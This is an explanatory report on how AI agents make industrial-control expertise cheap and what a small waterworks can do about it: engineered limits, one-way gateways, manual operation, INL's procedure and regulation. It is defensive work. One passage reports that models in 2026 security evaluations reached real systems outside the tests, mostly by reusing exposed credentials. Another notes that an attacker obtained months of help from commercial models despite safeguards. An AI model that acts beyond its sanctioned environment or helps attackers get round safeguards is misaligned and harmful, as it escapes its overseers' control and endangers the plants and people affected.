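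### Does scarce skill protect plants today?

Many attacks on industrial sites never needed much skill. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the device security company Finite State, told Alspach that a lot of what he had seen in OT "does not require anything particularly novel". The NCSC likewise found that recent attacks using AI involved no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

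Economics may explain better than attackers' skill why so many weakly protected plants went unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, argues that most internet users go unharmed each year, even though many neglect their security, because someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average, including the failed attacks. Knowing a person's dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. By the same reasoning, a badly protected plant may have been safe because attacking plants of its kind wasn't profitable.

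But the dog example still takes labour, and an agent makes labour cheap. A weakness that takes no brilliance to exploit may still take a competent person a week to find, and few competent people had a week to spend on one small town. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that attackers can now write code for a single target and then throw it away, because it takes them only "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Those figures are probably not measurements, but he is right that such code now takes less money and time to write.

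Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar point when he launched the agency's annual review in November 2026. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This was possible partly because looking for organisations' mistakes took a lot of expert time.

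Easier access to expertise would therefore weaken any defence that relies on attackers needing knowledge or time. It would not weaken the security of a controller connected to the internet with its factory password, because attackers already need no expertise to get in.

### Do agents supply the skill?

The obvious gap in an AI agent's expertise is site knowledge, because no model learned the details of this particular waterworks in training. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding software flaws, the advantage will move to whatever people still do better, such as "niche skills, cyber-physical operations, or insider threats". Spoiling the chlorine at the waterworks would draw on all three.

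Agents can get some of this knowledge from engineering files or by trial and error, as the laboratory tests showed. But files don't record the operators' habits, and experimenting on a live plant risks alerting the operators. Agents make general intrusion skill and knowledge of industrial equipment easier to get, and some site knowledge too, but they don't make it easier to rehearse an attack on a physical copy of the plant. Owners who rely on an obscure protocol therefore lose more protection than owners whose attackers must overdose a town's water for hours without anyone noticing.

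Attackers also may not be using what the models can do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) pointed out that a model's test scores are a poor measure of danger until attackers adopt it, and that adoption was still low. It predicted that criminals would adopt AI if it made their existing operations much cheaper, and that beginners would follow once the tools hid the technical details.

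Both things have since happened, at least for ordinary intrusion. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the falling cost mainly to ready-made attack frameworks, originally written for security testing, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Three weeks earlier, Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the large number of newly discovered flaws. The two reports are compatible, since attackers can switch to AI without the total number of successful attacks rising much. For attacks on controllers, the evidence of adoption is still limited to a handful of cases.

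A more serious objection is that AI developers' safeguards may keep attackers from easily getting this expertise. Developers try to make their models refuse to help with attacks, and they can close the accounts of customers who misuse them. AISI ran its hardest test with the safeguards off, so the test doesn't show whether safeguards would stop an attacker.

The Monterrey attacker got months of work out of two commercial models despite the lock, and the illegal resellers weaken it further. But open-weight models matter most in the long run, because anyone can download one and run it privately, where its developer can't monitor or withdraw it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report on the NCSC's latest advice, the agency reasons that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, so they will probably match the hacking ability of today's leading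 models during 2027.

On those figures, safeguards give an owner months of extra time. That is useful if the plant's next planned outage is in the spring, but it helps little in choosing a controller, since a device installed today may still be running in 2040.

### Does anything else stop the newly able attacker?

Most people don't want to harm a waterworks, and a capable model won't change that. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but is highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale.

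How much these defences weaken also depends on who the attackers are. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a June 2026 speech in which Horne attributed that share to governments. Hostile states employ their own specialists, so the expertise barrier only delayed them. Easier access to expertise lets a state cover more targets with the same specialists, which is a smaller change than turning an amateur into an expert.

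Lack of motive will stop some potential new attackers, but not all of them. The developers of ZionSiphon, the unfinished malware aimed at Israeli water plants, evidently wanted to do damage and may have lacked the skill. The NCSC judged it highly likely in 2025 that AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into networks. Owners also can't control attackers' motives, since no utility can prevent a war abroad that makes it a target.

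Defenders have AI too, and the NCSC argues in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they run the environment and can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour there. In one project, the British government used AI to search its own networks. The project began as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential security issues in live systems, some of them critical. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* cites work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, investigate suspicious activity and automate the response.

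Owners of industrial systems might gain more than most from AI agents. Wieczorek told Alspach that there may be only 12 of a given system in the world, all of them vital to one municipality. No security company would develop a product for 12 customers, but an AI agent could help tailor protection for them.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less hopeful about the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. Automated systems learn well from clear signals, and an attacker's tool gets one when it succeeds, but a defender often can't tell whether a measure worked. Attackers also usually lose little when an attack fails, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they feared, so someone has to weigh each action and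 answer for it.

Chismon's argument about organisations in general applies with more force to a plant, because an agent that blocks a suspicious command to the dosing PLC may be blocking an operator in the middle of an emergency. He suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. On those criteria, the waterworks could let an AI read its firewall logs today, since a wrong conclusion would waste an hour of someone's time, but it should not let an AI rewrite the dosing program.

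The annual review and Chismon's post are compatible, because the review also warns that the defenders' advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. Small utilities are poorly equipped to use that advantage. An owner who can't update a 15-year-old controller has lost much of the power to change the environment, and a town with two operators has nobody free to work through hundreds of potential security issues. Defensive AI may offset much of the attackers' gain at a large power company but do little for a small waterworks.

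### Seven defences that rely on scarcity

Obscure equipment and protocols protect a system only while attackers don't know how they work, so this defence weakens the most if expertise becomes easy to get. Harry Thomas, founder of the industrial security company Frenos, told Alspach that attackers can now learn from AI what they might once have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system. Unfamiliar controllers still slowed the agents in PLCBench, but that delay lasts only until somebody shares a tool for the device.

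Slow patching relies on intrusion skill and knowledge of the product both being scarce. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers can study it for clues to the flaw, and every plant is exposed until it installs the fix. Few people bothered to do this for niche products. The NCSC warned in 2025, before the latest models, that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Horne said in June 2026 that attackers were "highly likely" to be using AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. A plant that patches once a year has always been exposed for months at a time, but an attack during those months is now more likely. Since the plant usually can't patch its controllers faster, its best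 response is to make them harder to reach.

Weak logins behind a boundary protect a system only as long as few intruders have the general skill to get through it. An owner may leave the factory password on an HMI because only staff can reach it. Agents are good at exploiting this habit. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. A strong password works against experts and beginners alike, and the gateway at Monterrey held because its password was hard to guess. Replacing weak passwords is among the cheapest repairs an owner can make.

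An attacker's limited patience protects a firewall whose rules nobody has tested. Suppose the waterworks' firewall has 300 rules, and one of them, left over from a repair, lets the billing computer contact the engineering workstation. A human intruder might try the most likely routes and give up before finding it. The NCSC says the new attack frameworks search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately, and that a forgotten key can now be "found in minutes" after going unnoticed for years. The owner can use AI too, and has the list of rules, which the attacker lacks. An AI can check a printed copy of the list without touching the plant.

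Detection paced for slow human intruders also depends on the limits of human patience and the time a person needs to explore an unfamiliar network. If the contractor reviews the waterworks' logs on the first Monday of each month, he would have had several chances to catch the people who spent six months inside the Ukrainian power companies. The Booz Allen agents that Townsend described reached the control network within minutes, so he would have had no chance to catch them before they got there.

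Although attacks run by current frameworks are fast, the NCSC finds that they are noisy and easy to detect. It warns that this may change if the frameworks' developers start to value stealth. For now, alarms that alert someone immediately are more useful than they used to be, while monthly reviews are much less useful.

An owner who chooses a low security level is relying on an estimate that few attackers have automation skills. The owner may not notice when that stops being true, because nothing alerts them when the estimate goes out of date.

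Being too small to attract attention works as a defence when attacks take a lot of time and organisation. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only if the attacker can see which targets are valuable and a few targets hold most of the value. The attacker therefore ignores nearly everyone else. A small-town waterworks has little worth stealing, and until recently a person would have had to study it individually. If that study costs only a few dollars, the attacker has less reason to be selective. McConnell thinks more attacks at a faster pace could put more utilities within reach.

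Small towns still have one advantage, which is that attackers have little to gain from them. This deters criminals more than it deters activists, who may want only publicity and don't need to make a profit.

The table collects these judgements. They are inferences from how each defence works, since nobody has measured how much protection any of them has lost.

| Defence | Part of the expertise barrier it uses | Effect of cheap expertise | What is left |
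|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure equipment and protocols | Knowledge of industrial equipment | Very large | Some delay, until somebody shares a tool |
| Slow patching | Intrusion skill and knowledge of industrial equipment | Large where attackers can reach the device | Whatever keeps them from reaching it |
| Weak logins behind a boundary | Intrusion skill | Large | The boundary |
| Untested firewall rules | Patience | Large if any rule is wrong | The rules that are right |
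| Detection paced for slow intruders | Patience and time to explore | Very large | Noisy attacks, if someone is listening |
| A low chosen security level | Knowledge of industrial equipment | None on the measures, large on the reason for choosing them | Protection against unskilled attackers |
| Being too small to attract attention | Patience and organisation | Moderate | Most attackers' lack of motive |

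Several of these defences can fail together. An owner might accept old software because the controller is obscure, accept a weak password because the controller is behind a firewall, and leave the firewall untested because the town is small. An agent that gives attackers the expertise they lack weakens all of these apparent layers of protection at once.

### The waterworks in numbers

A calculation shows how much can depend on know-how alone. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that people try to harm the waterworks 100 times a year. The chance that an attempt reaches the control network is 0.1, the chance that the attacker then has the know-how to cause harm is 0.02, and the chance of getting past the plant's physical limits, such as the size of the dosing pump, is 0.5. Multiplying gives the expected number of harmful events:

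100 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

Suppose agents raise the chance that an attacker has the know-how to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The result is 2.5 events a year, 25 times as many as before. The owner can't take this know-how away from attackers, but can change the chances that come before and after it in the calculation.

| Situation | Reaches the control network | Has the know-how | Gets past physical limits | Harmful events a year |
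|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise is scarce | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expertise is cheap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cheap, with reach cut | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheap, with stronger physical limits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cheap, with both improvements | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Either improvement alone would leave the rate above one event every ten years. Together they reduce it to one every twenty, which is lower than when attackers lacked expertise. The owner of this hypothetical plant had been relying on a factor of 0.02 that wasn't recorded in any budget or drawing.

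Multiplying these chances is valid only if each one is the chance for attackers who got through the previous step. People usually estimate each chance as an average over all attackers, but attackers who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose that only 2 of the 100 attempts come from people with the know-how, and that half of those attempts reach the control network, along with 9 of the other 98. The averages are still 0.1 for reach and 0.02 for know-how, but the expected number of harmful events is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, five times the original answer.

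AI adds further links between these factors. The same agent gets through the firewall and studies the controller, so a better model is more likely to succeed at both. An attacker who gets in can also use the connection to learn about the process. Expertise can affect the last factor too, because someone who understands the plant may choose a harm that its limits don't cover. For example, a small dosing pump prevents a chlorine overdose, but an attacker could still shut off the water.

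The figure of 100 attempts is the least certain. If attacks become easier, more people can try them, and each person can try more often. At 200 attempts a year, the improved waterworks is back to one harmful event every ten years, and at 1,000 it has one every two years.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), from SaferAI and other organisations, attempted this kind of calculation with real estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different cyberattacks, each combining the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time raised the total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, so a calculation like the waterworks one, which at first changes only know-how, may understate the added risk.

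Nine security experts estimated AI's effects for one of these models, and they disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues also found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, which is a reason not to consider only amateurs. They recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. Invented numbers are even less reliable, and are useful only for comparing where the owner's money would do the most good.

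The waterworks calculation also weights all harmful events equally. In a SANS survey cited by an industry coalition, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). A three-day lockout would be a nuisance for those organisations but could be an emergency for many of the others.

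### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest range, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. The summary of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and says organisations may need to review risks they had accepted as manageable.

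For the waterworks, the second point matters more. An accepted risk is a written decision to leave a weakness unfixed, often because the owner believes nobody would bother to exploit it. The owner could check which accepted risks would still be acceptable if the attacker were an experienced control engineer with plenty of time. A weak password on the HMI would probably be unacceptable, but an old PLC with no path to any other network might still be acceptable.

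The NCSC said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards, and it expected such attacks to be detectable. The test behind the advice involved no industrial equipment, so applying it to a plant requires some judgement.

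The advice to patch "within hours (rather than days)", for example, concerns systems connected to the internet. The waterworks can follow it for its firewall and remote access computer, but nobody could follow it for the dosing PLC, which has to wait for the vendor's tests and a planned outage.

The NCSC's advice on old equipment fits the plant better. It says that an organisation that can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system should plan to replace it or take it offline, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. A dosing PLC that the contractor can reach through his own mobile modem is such a system.

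## Defences that hold against an expert attacker

The owner of the small waterworks can check each of the plant's defences by asking whether it would still limit harm if the attacker knew the plant as well as its engineers do. Cryptographers have applied a similar rule since the nineteenth century, designing ciphers that stay secure when the enemy knows everything about them except the key.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US Department of Energy research centre, uses a harsher version of this test. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells owners to assume that the attacker has already got in, holds every password, understands the critical equipment, and can call on engineers and tools. Under that assumption, firewalls and gateways provide no protection. Owners need the milder test to choose barriers and INL's version to plan for a barrier failing.

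### Engineered limits

An engineered limit is a physical or hard-wired feature that caps the harm no matter what commands the software sends. Freeman and colleagues describe a storage tank that a pump fills under the control of a PLC. A separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. An attacker who controls the PLC can order the pump to keep running, but the pump has no electricity. Knowing about the switch doesn't help the attacker, because no message can move it. Somebody standing next to the tank could still disable the switch, so INL claims only that nobody can cause the overflow by computer alone.

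A pressure relief valve doesn't need electricity, since a spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. It costs little to run beyond regular testing. It can still fail if it rusts shut, or if a worker closes the pipe leading to it and forgets to reopen it. Designers size the valve for the accidents they expect, so it may be too small if an attacker deliberately combines faults that would never happen together by chance.

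At the waterworks, the owner could fit a dosing pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Suppose that 50,000 litres of water an hour normally pass through the pipe, and the owner never wants more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre (these numbers are invented). If the pump can deliver at most 150 grams of chlorine an hour, then running it flat out gives:

150 grams ÷ 50,000 litres = 3 milligrams per litre

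That is within the limit. But if the water slows down, the same 150 grams goes into less water, and below 37,500 litres an hour the concentration passes 4 milligrams a litre. So the owner also needs a flow switch in the pump's own power circuit to stop the pump when the flow drops below, say, 40,000 litres an hour.

A small pump is cheap, but it leaves the plant with less spare capacity. If a storm muddies the river and the water needs extra chlorine, the operators may be unable to add enough. The limit on the chlorine dose can also disappear without anyone noticing, for example when a contractor replaces the worn-out pump with a bigger one or a supplier delivers a stronger chlorine solution.

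*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) describes a pumping station whose owner wants to control it through a cloud service. The supplier and the cloud company both have good security, but INL's engineers ask what could happen if an attacker defeated it. The worst case they consider is pump damage that puts the station out of action for 18 months. Their ideal protection relies on physics, has no network connection, is visible to anyone, and works alongside existing protections. They suggest a timer relay, a simple device that can make a pump wait between starts.

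They also recommend removing features the plant doesn't need. The station's designers considered an electronic drive that could vary the pump's speed on commands from the network. The pump only had to turn on and off, so they chose a plain relay, which gives an intruder no way to change the pump's speed. The waterworks could do the same with its main supply pump, but not with its dosing pump, whose speed has to vary.

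Whether this kind of protection is independent depends on how it is wired. A slide deck from the American Public Works Association (APWA) suggests putting a pressure switch downstream of each pump and wiring it to the pump controller, to keep water mains from bursting. This works against an expert attacker if the switch itself breaks the pump's power circuit. But if the switch only sends a reading to the controller's software, an attacker who can change that software can make it ignore the reading.

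Programmable safety systems have the same weakness because they are computers. They can respond to far more complicated dangers than a spring or a float can, and a refinery could not do without one. But when a safety system shares a network with the equipment it protects, an intruder who reaches that equipment can try to reprogram the safety system, as the Triton attackers did. Keeping the safety system on its own network costs more in cables, spare parts and visits, but it gives an expert fewer opportunities to attack.

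### Gateways, keys and switches

Engineered limits bound the damage an intruder can do. Other physical measures make it harder to send commands in the first place.

A unidirectional gateway typically has a light source on the control network's side and a light detector on the office side, with an optical fibre between them. The office side has nothing to transmit with, so an attacker cannot send a message inwards through the gateway, however well they understand the plant. The main drawback is inconvenience. Network software normally requires a reply confirming that each message arrived, so the gateway needs special software at both ends to work without one. The contractor can also no longer service the PLC from home. An attacker can still bypass the gateway, for example through a mobile modem or an infected laptop that somebody carries into the plant.

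Some PLCs have a key switch on the front. In one position the controller accepts a new program, and in another it only runs the program it has. If the hardware enforces the setting, nobody can replace the program over the network until someone at the plant turns the key. Every legitimate program change then also needs a site visit, which tempts staff to leave the key in the programming position, as reportedly happened with the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh. On some models the controller's own software enforces the setting, so the protection is only as secure as that software. The key also can't block bad set points, because operators have to be able to change them while the plant is running.

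Remote access can be off by default. If the contractor needs two hours a month, the operators could leave his modem unpowered and switch it on through a timer that turns it off again. Outsiders could then reach the PLC for about 0.3 percent of the time. The risk falls by less than the connection time does, because an attacker who has infected the contractor's laptop will be connected during those two hours. An attacker who knows the plant well may also know the contractor's name and could phone the operators pretending to be him, so they should call back on a number they already have. The arrangement works poorly at an unstaffed pumping station, where somebody has to drive out to press the switch.

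### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation limits the harm after the other defences have failed. Operators take the PLC out of the circuit, work the pumps and valves with local switches, read mechanical gauges and measure chlorine with a portable kit. This works against an expert only if the switches bypass the PLC. If "manual" means pressing buttons on the HMI, the intruder still has control.

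American utilities have had to rely on such skills. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that attacks in recent years forced dozens of them to take systems offline, operate manually, or suspend billing and customer services. *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026) describes the recovery in Braham, the Minnesota city whose treatment plant stopped in July 2026. Crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running in about 90 minutes, which required a clean backup as well as fast work. Braham has about 1,800 people, and a recovery that fast would be much harder in a large city.

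Labour is the main expense of manual operation. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024), which accompanies INL's training course, describes a fictional small utility whose staff drive one to two hours to reach the remote stations. The plan in the case study slides is to operate manually with contract workers for two weeks, then use emergency staffing.

The utility in the workbook also expects its staff to stay familiar with manual operation after the plant is automated. That is the least convincing assumption in the exercise, since people forget procedures they don't practise. The equipment changes too. *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (Menser, 2025) says that most American water systems are decades old and rely on analogue technology, so they can easily switch back to manual control. Menser calls this a temporary advantage, because new systems will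 depend on networked instruments. An owner who wants to keep manual control has to pay for local switches and gauges at each upgrade, and occasionally run the plant by hand for a day to check that it still can be.

### INL's procedure, applied to the waterworks

Idaho National Laboratory has combined these ideas into a procedure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Owners choose the worst outcomes, trace the systems and suppliers those outcomes depend on, work out what an attacker would need to cause them, and then remove the dependence.

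To choose the worst outcomes, the team scores each one on criteria such as safety, duration and cost, with 0 for no impact, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high. Suppose the waterworks scores a chlorine overdose 5 for safety, 1 for duration and 1 for cost, and a wrecked supply pump 1, 5 and 5. The wrecked pump ranks as worse, by 11 points to 7. If the owner counts safety three times, the overdose ranks as worse, by 17 to 13. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about what matters most, which the owner has to make openly.

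| Worst outcome | What it depends on | How to remove or reduce the dependence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much chlorine reaches the town | A pump able to deliver a dangerous dose | A smaller pump and a flow switch in its power circuit | A delivery of stronger solution |
| Too little chlorine reaches the town | The PLC and the one sensor it reads | A separate sensor with its own alarm, and daily tests by hand | Nobody responds to the alarm |
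| A wrecked supply pump leaves the town dry for months | A PLC that can start the pump as often as it likes | A timer relay | Other kinds of damage to the pump |
| The pumps stop for days | The PLC and the HMI | Local switches that bypass both, and trained staff | Staff run out of hours |

INL calls a measure a protection if it makes the outcome impossible to cause by computer alone, and a mitigation if it only makes the attack harder, easier to notice or cheaper to recover from. The smaller pump with its flow switch is a protection, while the separate chlorine alarm is a mitigation because it needs a person to act. The waterworks could have the alarm shut off the water automatically, but then an intruder or a faulty sensor could cut off the town's supply.

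Some of INL's advice does rely on attackers' ignorance. In the case study, the engineers recommend keeping the names of the product and the cloud company out of the public record. This takes almost no effort and may slow an attacker down, but the plant shouldn't depend on it.

The procedure deliberately gives little weight to how likely an attack is. This makes sense while nobody can estimate how many capable attackers there are, but it can also draw money away from likelier problems. Peterson (2026), an industrial security consultant, points out that ageing pipes and pumps are much more likely to cause an outage, and says he has gone weeks and months without drinkable water because of them. The full procedure is also beyond most small towns. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) reserves the laboratory's top-level engagements for organisations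 highly critical to national security, and WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Security* (2021) calls the method an advanced topic. A small utility could still fill in a table like the one above with its contractor in an afternoon.

### Detection and response at machine speed

Agents as fast as those in Booz Allen's laboratory could reach the control network before two operators, busy repairing a pump, look at an alarm. So some of the response has to be automatic, even though a mistaken response can cause an outage.

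Engineered limits and manual operation make those mistakes less harmful. If the waterworks can run for a week without its office network, software can cut the link between them at the first sign of trouble, and a false alarm leaves the manager without chlorine readings for an afternoon. At a plant that can't run without the link, the software has to wait for a person to decide whether to cut it.

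Monitoring is only a partial defence against a fully informed attacker, who would know what normal traffic looks like and which alarms the operators ignore. The best alarms detect actions the attacker can't avoid. In a plant as small as the waterworks, only two or three computers ever need to contact the PLC, so a message from any other machine is suspicious no matter who wrote it. This alarm would miss an intruder who has taken over one of the permitted computers.

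Freeman and colleagues want owners to look beyond the network too, at signs such as a missing shipment of critical parts or a break-in at a supplier. They report that one Ukrainian power company found intruders in its office network months before the 2015 blackout and acted against them, while none of the companies that lost power had noticed anything beforehand. That response may have spared the first company, though the attackers may have had other reasons for leaving it alone.

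AI can help defenders check whether a repair works. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another Department of Energy laboratory, built an agent called ALOHA on Anthropic's Claude. ALOHA rebuilds an attack from a person's written description and runs it against an isolated copy of the target. The defenders then strengthen the target, and ALOHA attacks again. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), rebuilding a sophisticated attack can otherwise take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

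The researchers tried ALOHA on a model water treatment plant that PNNL runs for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps, and the work took three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the usual time as "multiple weeks", which is PNNL's estimate, not a timed comparison. The researchers had also written some of the agent's tools in advance, so the three hours leave out part of the human effort. On the other hand, the test used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, and that model is now far behind the best ones.

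ALOHA's task was to reproduce an attack that someone had already described, so the result is weak evidence about finding unknown weaknesses. The result matters most for the sharing of attack details. PNNL observes that a company that has paid to reconstruct an attack has little incentive to pass on what it learned. If reconstruction becomes cheap, one laboratory could test a repair for every town that owns the same controller. The waterworks would depend on such a laboratory because it has no model plant of its own.

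### AI tools inside the control network

Defensive AI can expose a plant to the attacks it is meant to prevent. If the waterworks buys a monitoring tool that sends operating data to a cloud service and accepts instructions in return, the tool creates a new connection from the internet to the waterworks' controllers.

Nine agencies from seven countries warn in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) that AI can introduce new attack paths that outsiders can reach from the internet, and that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that needs an internet connection. They advise owners to ask whether a product can run on site and to insist on being able to turn its AI features off. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI never has standing access to the plant. Where the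 data goes to a business network, they prefer one-way transfers.

The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. It tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. It warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms may distract them.

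Training an AI tool may mean collecting years of readings, network diagrams and control logic in one place. Anyone who stole this site knowledge could use it to plan a more precise attack.

This advice is a year old, and models have improved greatly since. Better models weaken the argument about invented information but don't remove it. The argument about connections doesn't depend on the model's quality, because an attacker can use an inbound path however good the software's advice is. The waterworks could safely let an AI in the office study copies of its readings that arrive through a unidirectional gateway. Software that cuts the office link automatically can sit on the plant's side and follow a simple fixed rule, without a language model.

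### Who must do this, and who can pay

American law requires little of this from water utilities. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, October 2026) explains that the EPA has no clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules on them. It can require risk assessments and emergency plans, and act on critical flaws in an emergency. In 2023 the EPA tried to go further by reinterpreting existing rules, but gave up after Republican-led states and industry groups sued (SEJ, *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect*, 2026). In May 2024 it found that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected did not meet even the existing requirements, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Cybersecurity and Water System Risk*.

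By contrast, the companies that run the American high-voltage grid must follow security standards known as NERC CIP. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, requires medium-sized and large organisations in energy, drinking water and other fields to manage cyber risks and to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. It generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than 10 million euros, so a waterworks with two operators would usually fall outside it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds duties for manufacturers of connected products, and its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027.

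The same gap exists in the United States. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky count about 45,000 water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, and say that many of them lie outside the EPA's authority and lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security. Citing a senator's press release, they also say that about 80 percent of all systems lack basic protections. Their five-part plan would strengthen defences at large utilities, give small ones hands-on help, and provide federal support for both.

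Congress is considering two rival approaches to water cybersecurity. In August 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year. Republicans and the industry have long fought such standards, according to Willson (2026) in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* contrasts direct EPA authority with a House bill that would have the water sector lead its own standards body, modelled on the electricity sector's.

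Peterson objects to broad mandates because he thinks a long list of controls and a demanding regulatory programme are the last thing a small utility needs. For systems serving fewer than 100,000 people, or perhaps 10,000, he would require fewer than five measures, such as taking OT off the open internet and putting a firewall between IT and OT, costing no more than $50,000 a year. He would also require these utilities to test regularly whether they can deliver safe water without automation. He would reserve full security programmes for the 485 largest utilities, which serve about half the population and can't easily run by hand.

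Peterson disagrees with Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky about how well large utilities are protected. They say even the systems serving most of the population have not adopted the advanced protections common in aviation or nuclear power. Peterson knows many large utilities with solid security programmes that go back ten years or more, but he admits that he mostly meets the ones that care about security.

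Peterson's short list suits the waterworks well, because disconnection and manual operation both work even against an expert attacker. However, the list omits engineered limits, and manual operation can't protect people who have already drunk contaminated water. His claim that small utilities don't need money for security is also doubtful, since $50,000 might pay an operator's wages for a year. The Senate bill would not cover that amount either, because $600 million spread evenly over roughly 50,000 systems is $12,000 each.

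For now, help reaches small towns unevenly. EPA has announced $11.75 million for ten projects on cybersecurity and extreme weather, but only for midsize and large systems. In Texas, a six-month federal pilot is testing cybersecurity and AI tools, free to the utilities, and may lead to a national programme, according to Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*.

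Charities are trying to fill part of the gap. The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group with roots in the DEF CON hacker conference, are developing a package of protections that many small utilities could copy (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Local water utilities are under cyber attack*). DEF CON Franklin wants grants to pay security companies for the work, but its founder said the federal government ultimately has to step in (Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The Water Watch Center opened in August to offer such help, and more than 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Even if all of them were small, they would make up about one in 450 of the country's small systems.

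Idaho is using grants as a cheaper way to get engineered limits built. Its environmental department gives extra credit to communities that include INL's approach when they apply for grants to repair or replace their water systems. According to Menser, 45 percent of those who replied to letters of interest the department sent in autumn 2024 said they would include it. These are only intentions, and nobody has yet tested the resulting plants against an attacker. But the incentive reaches consulting engineers while they are still choosing the pumps, when a smaller pump or a hand switch adds little to the bill.
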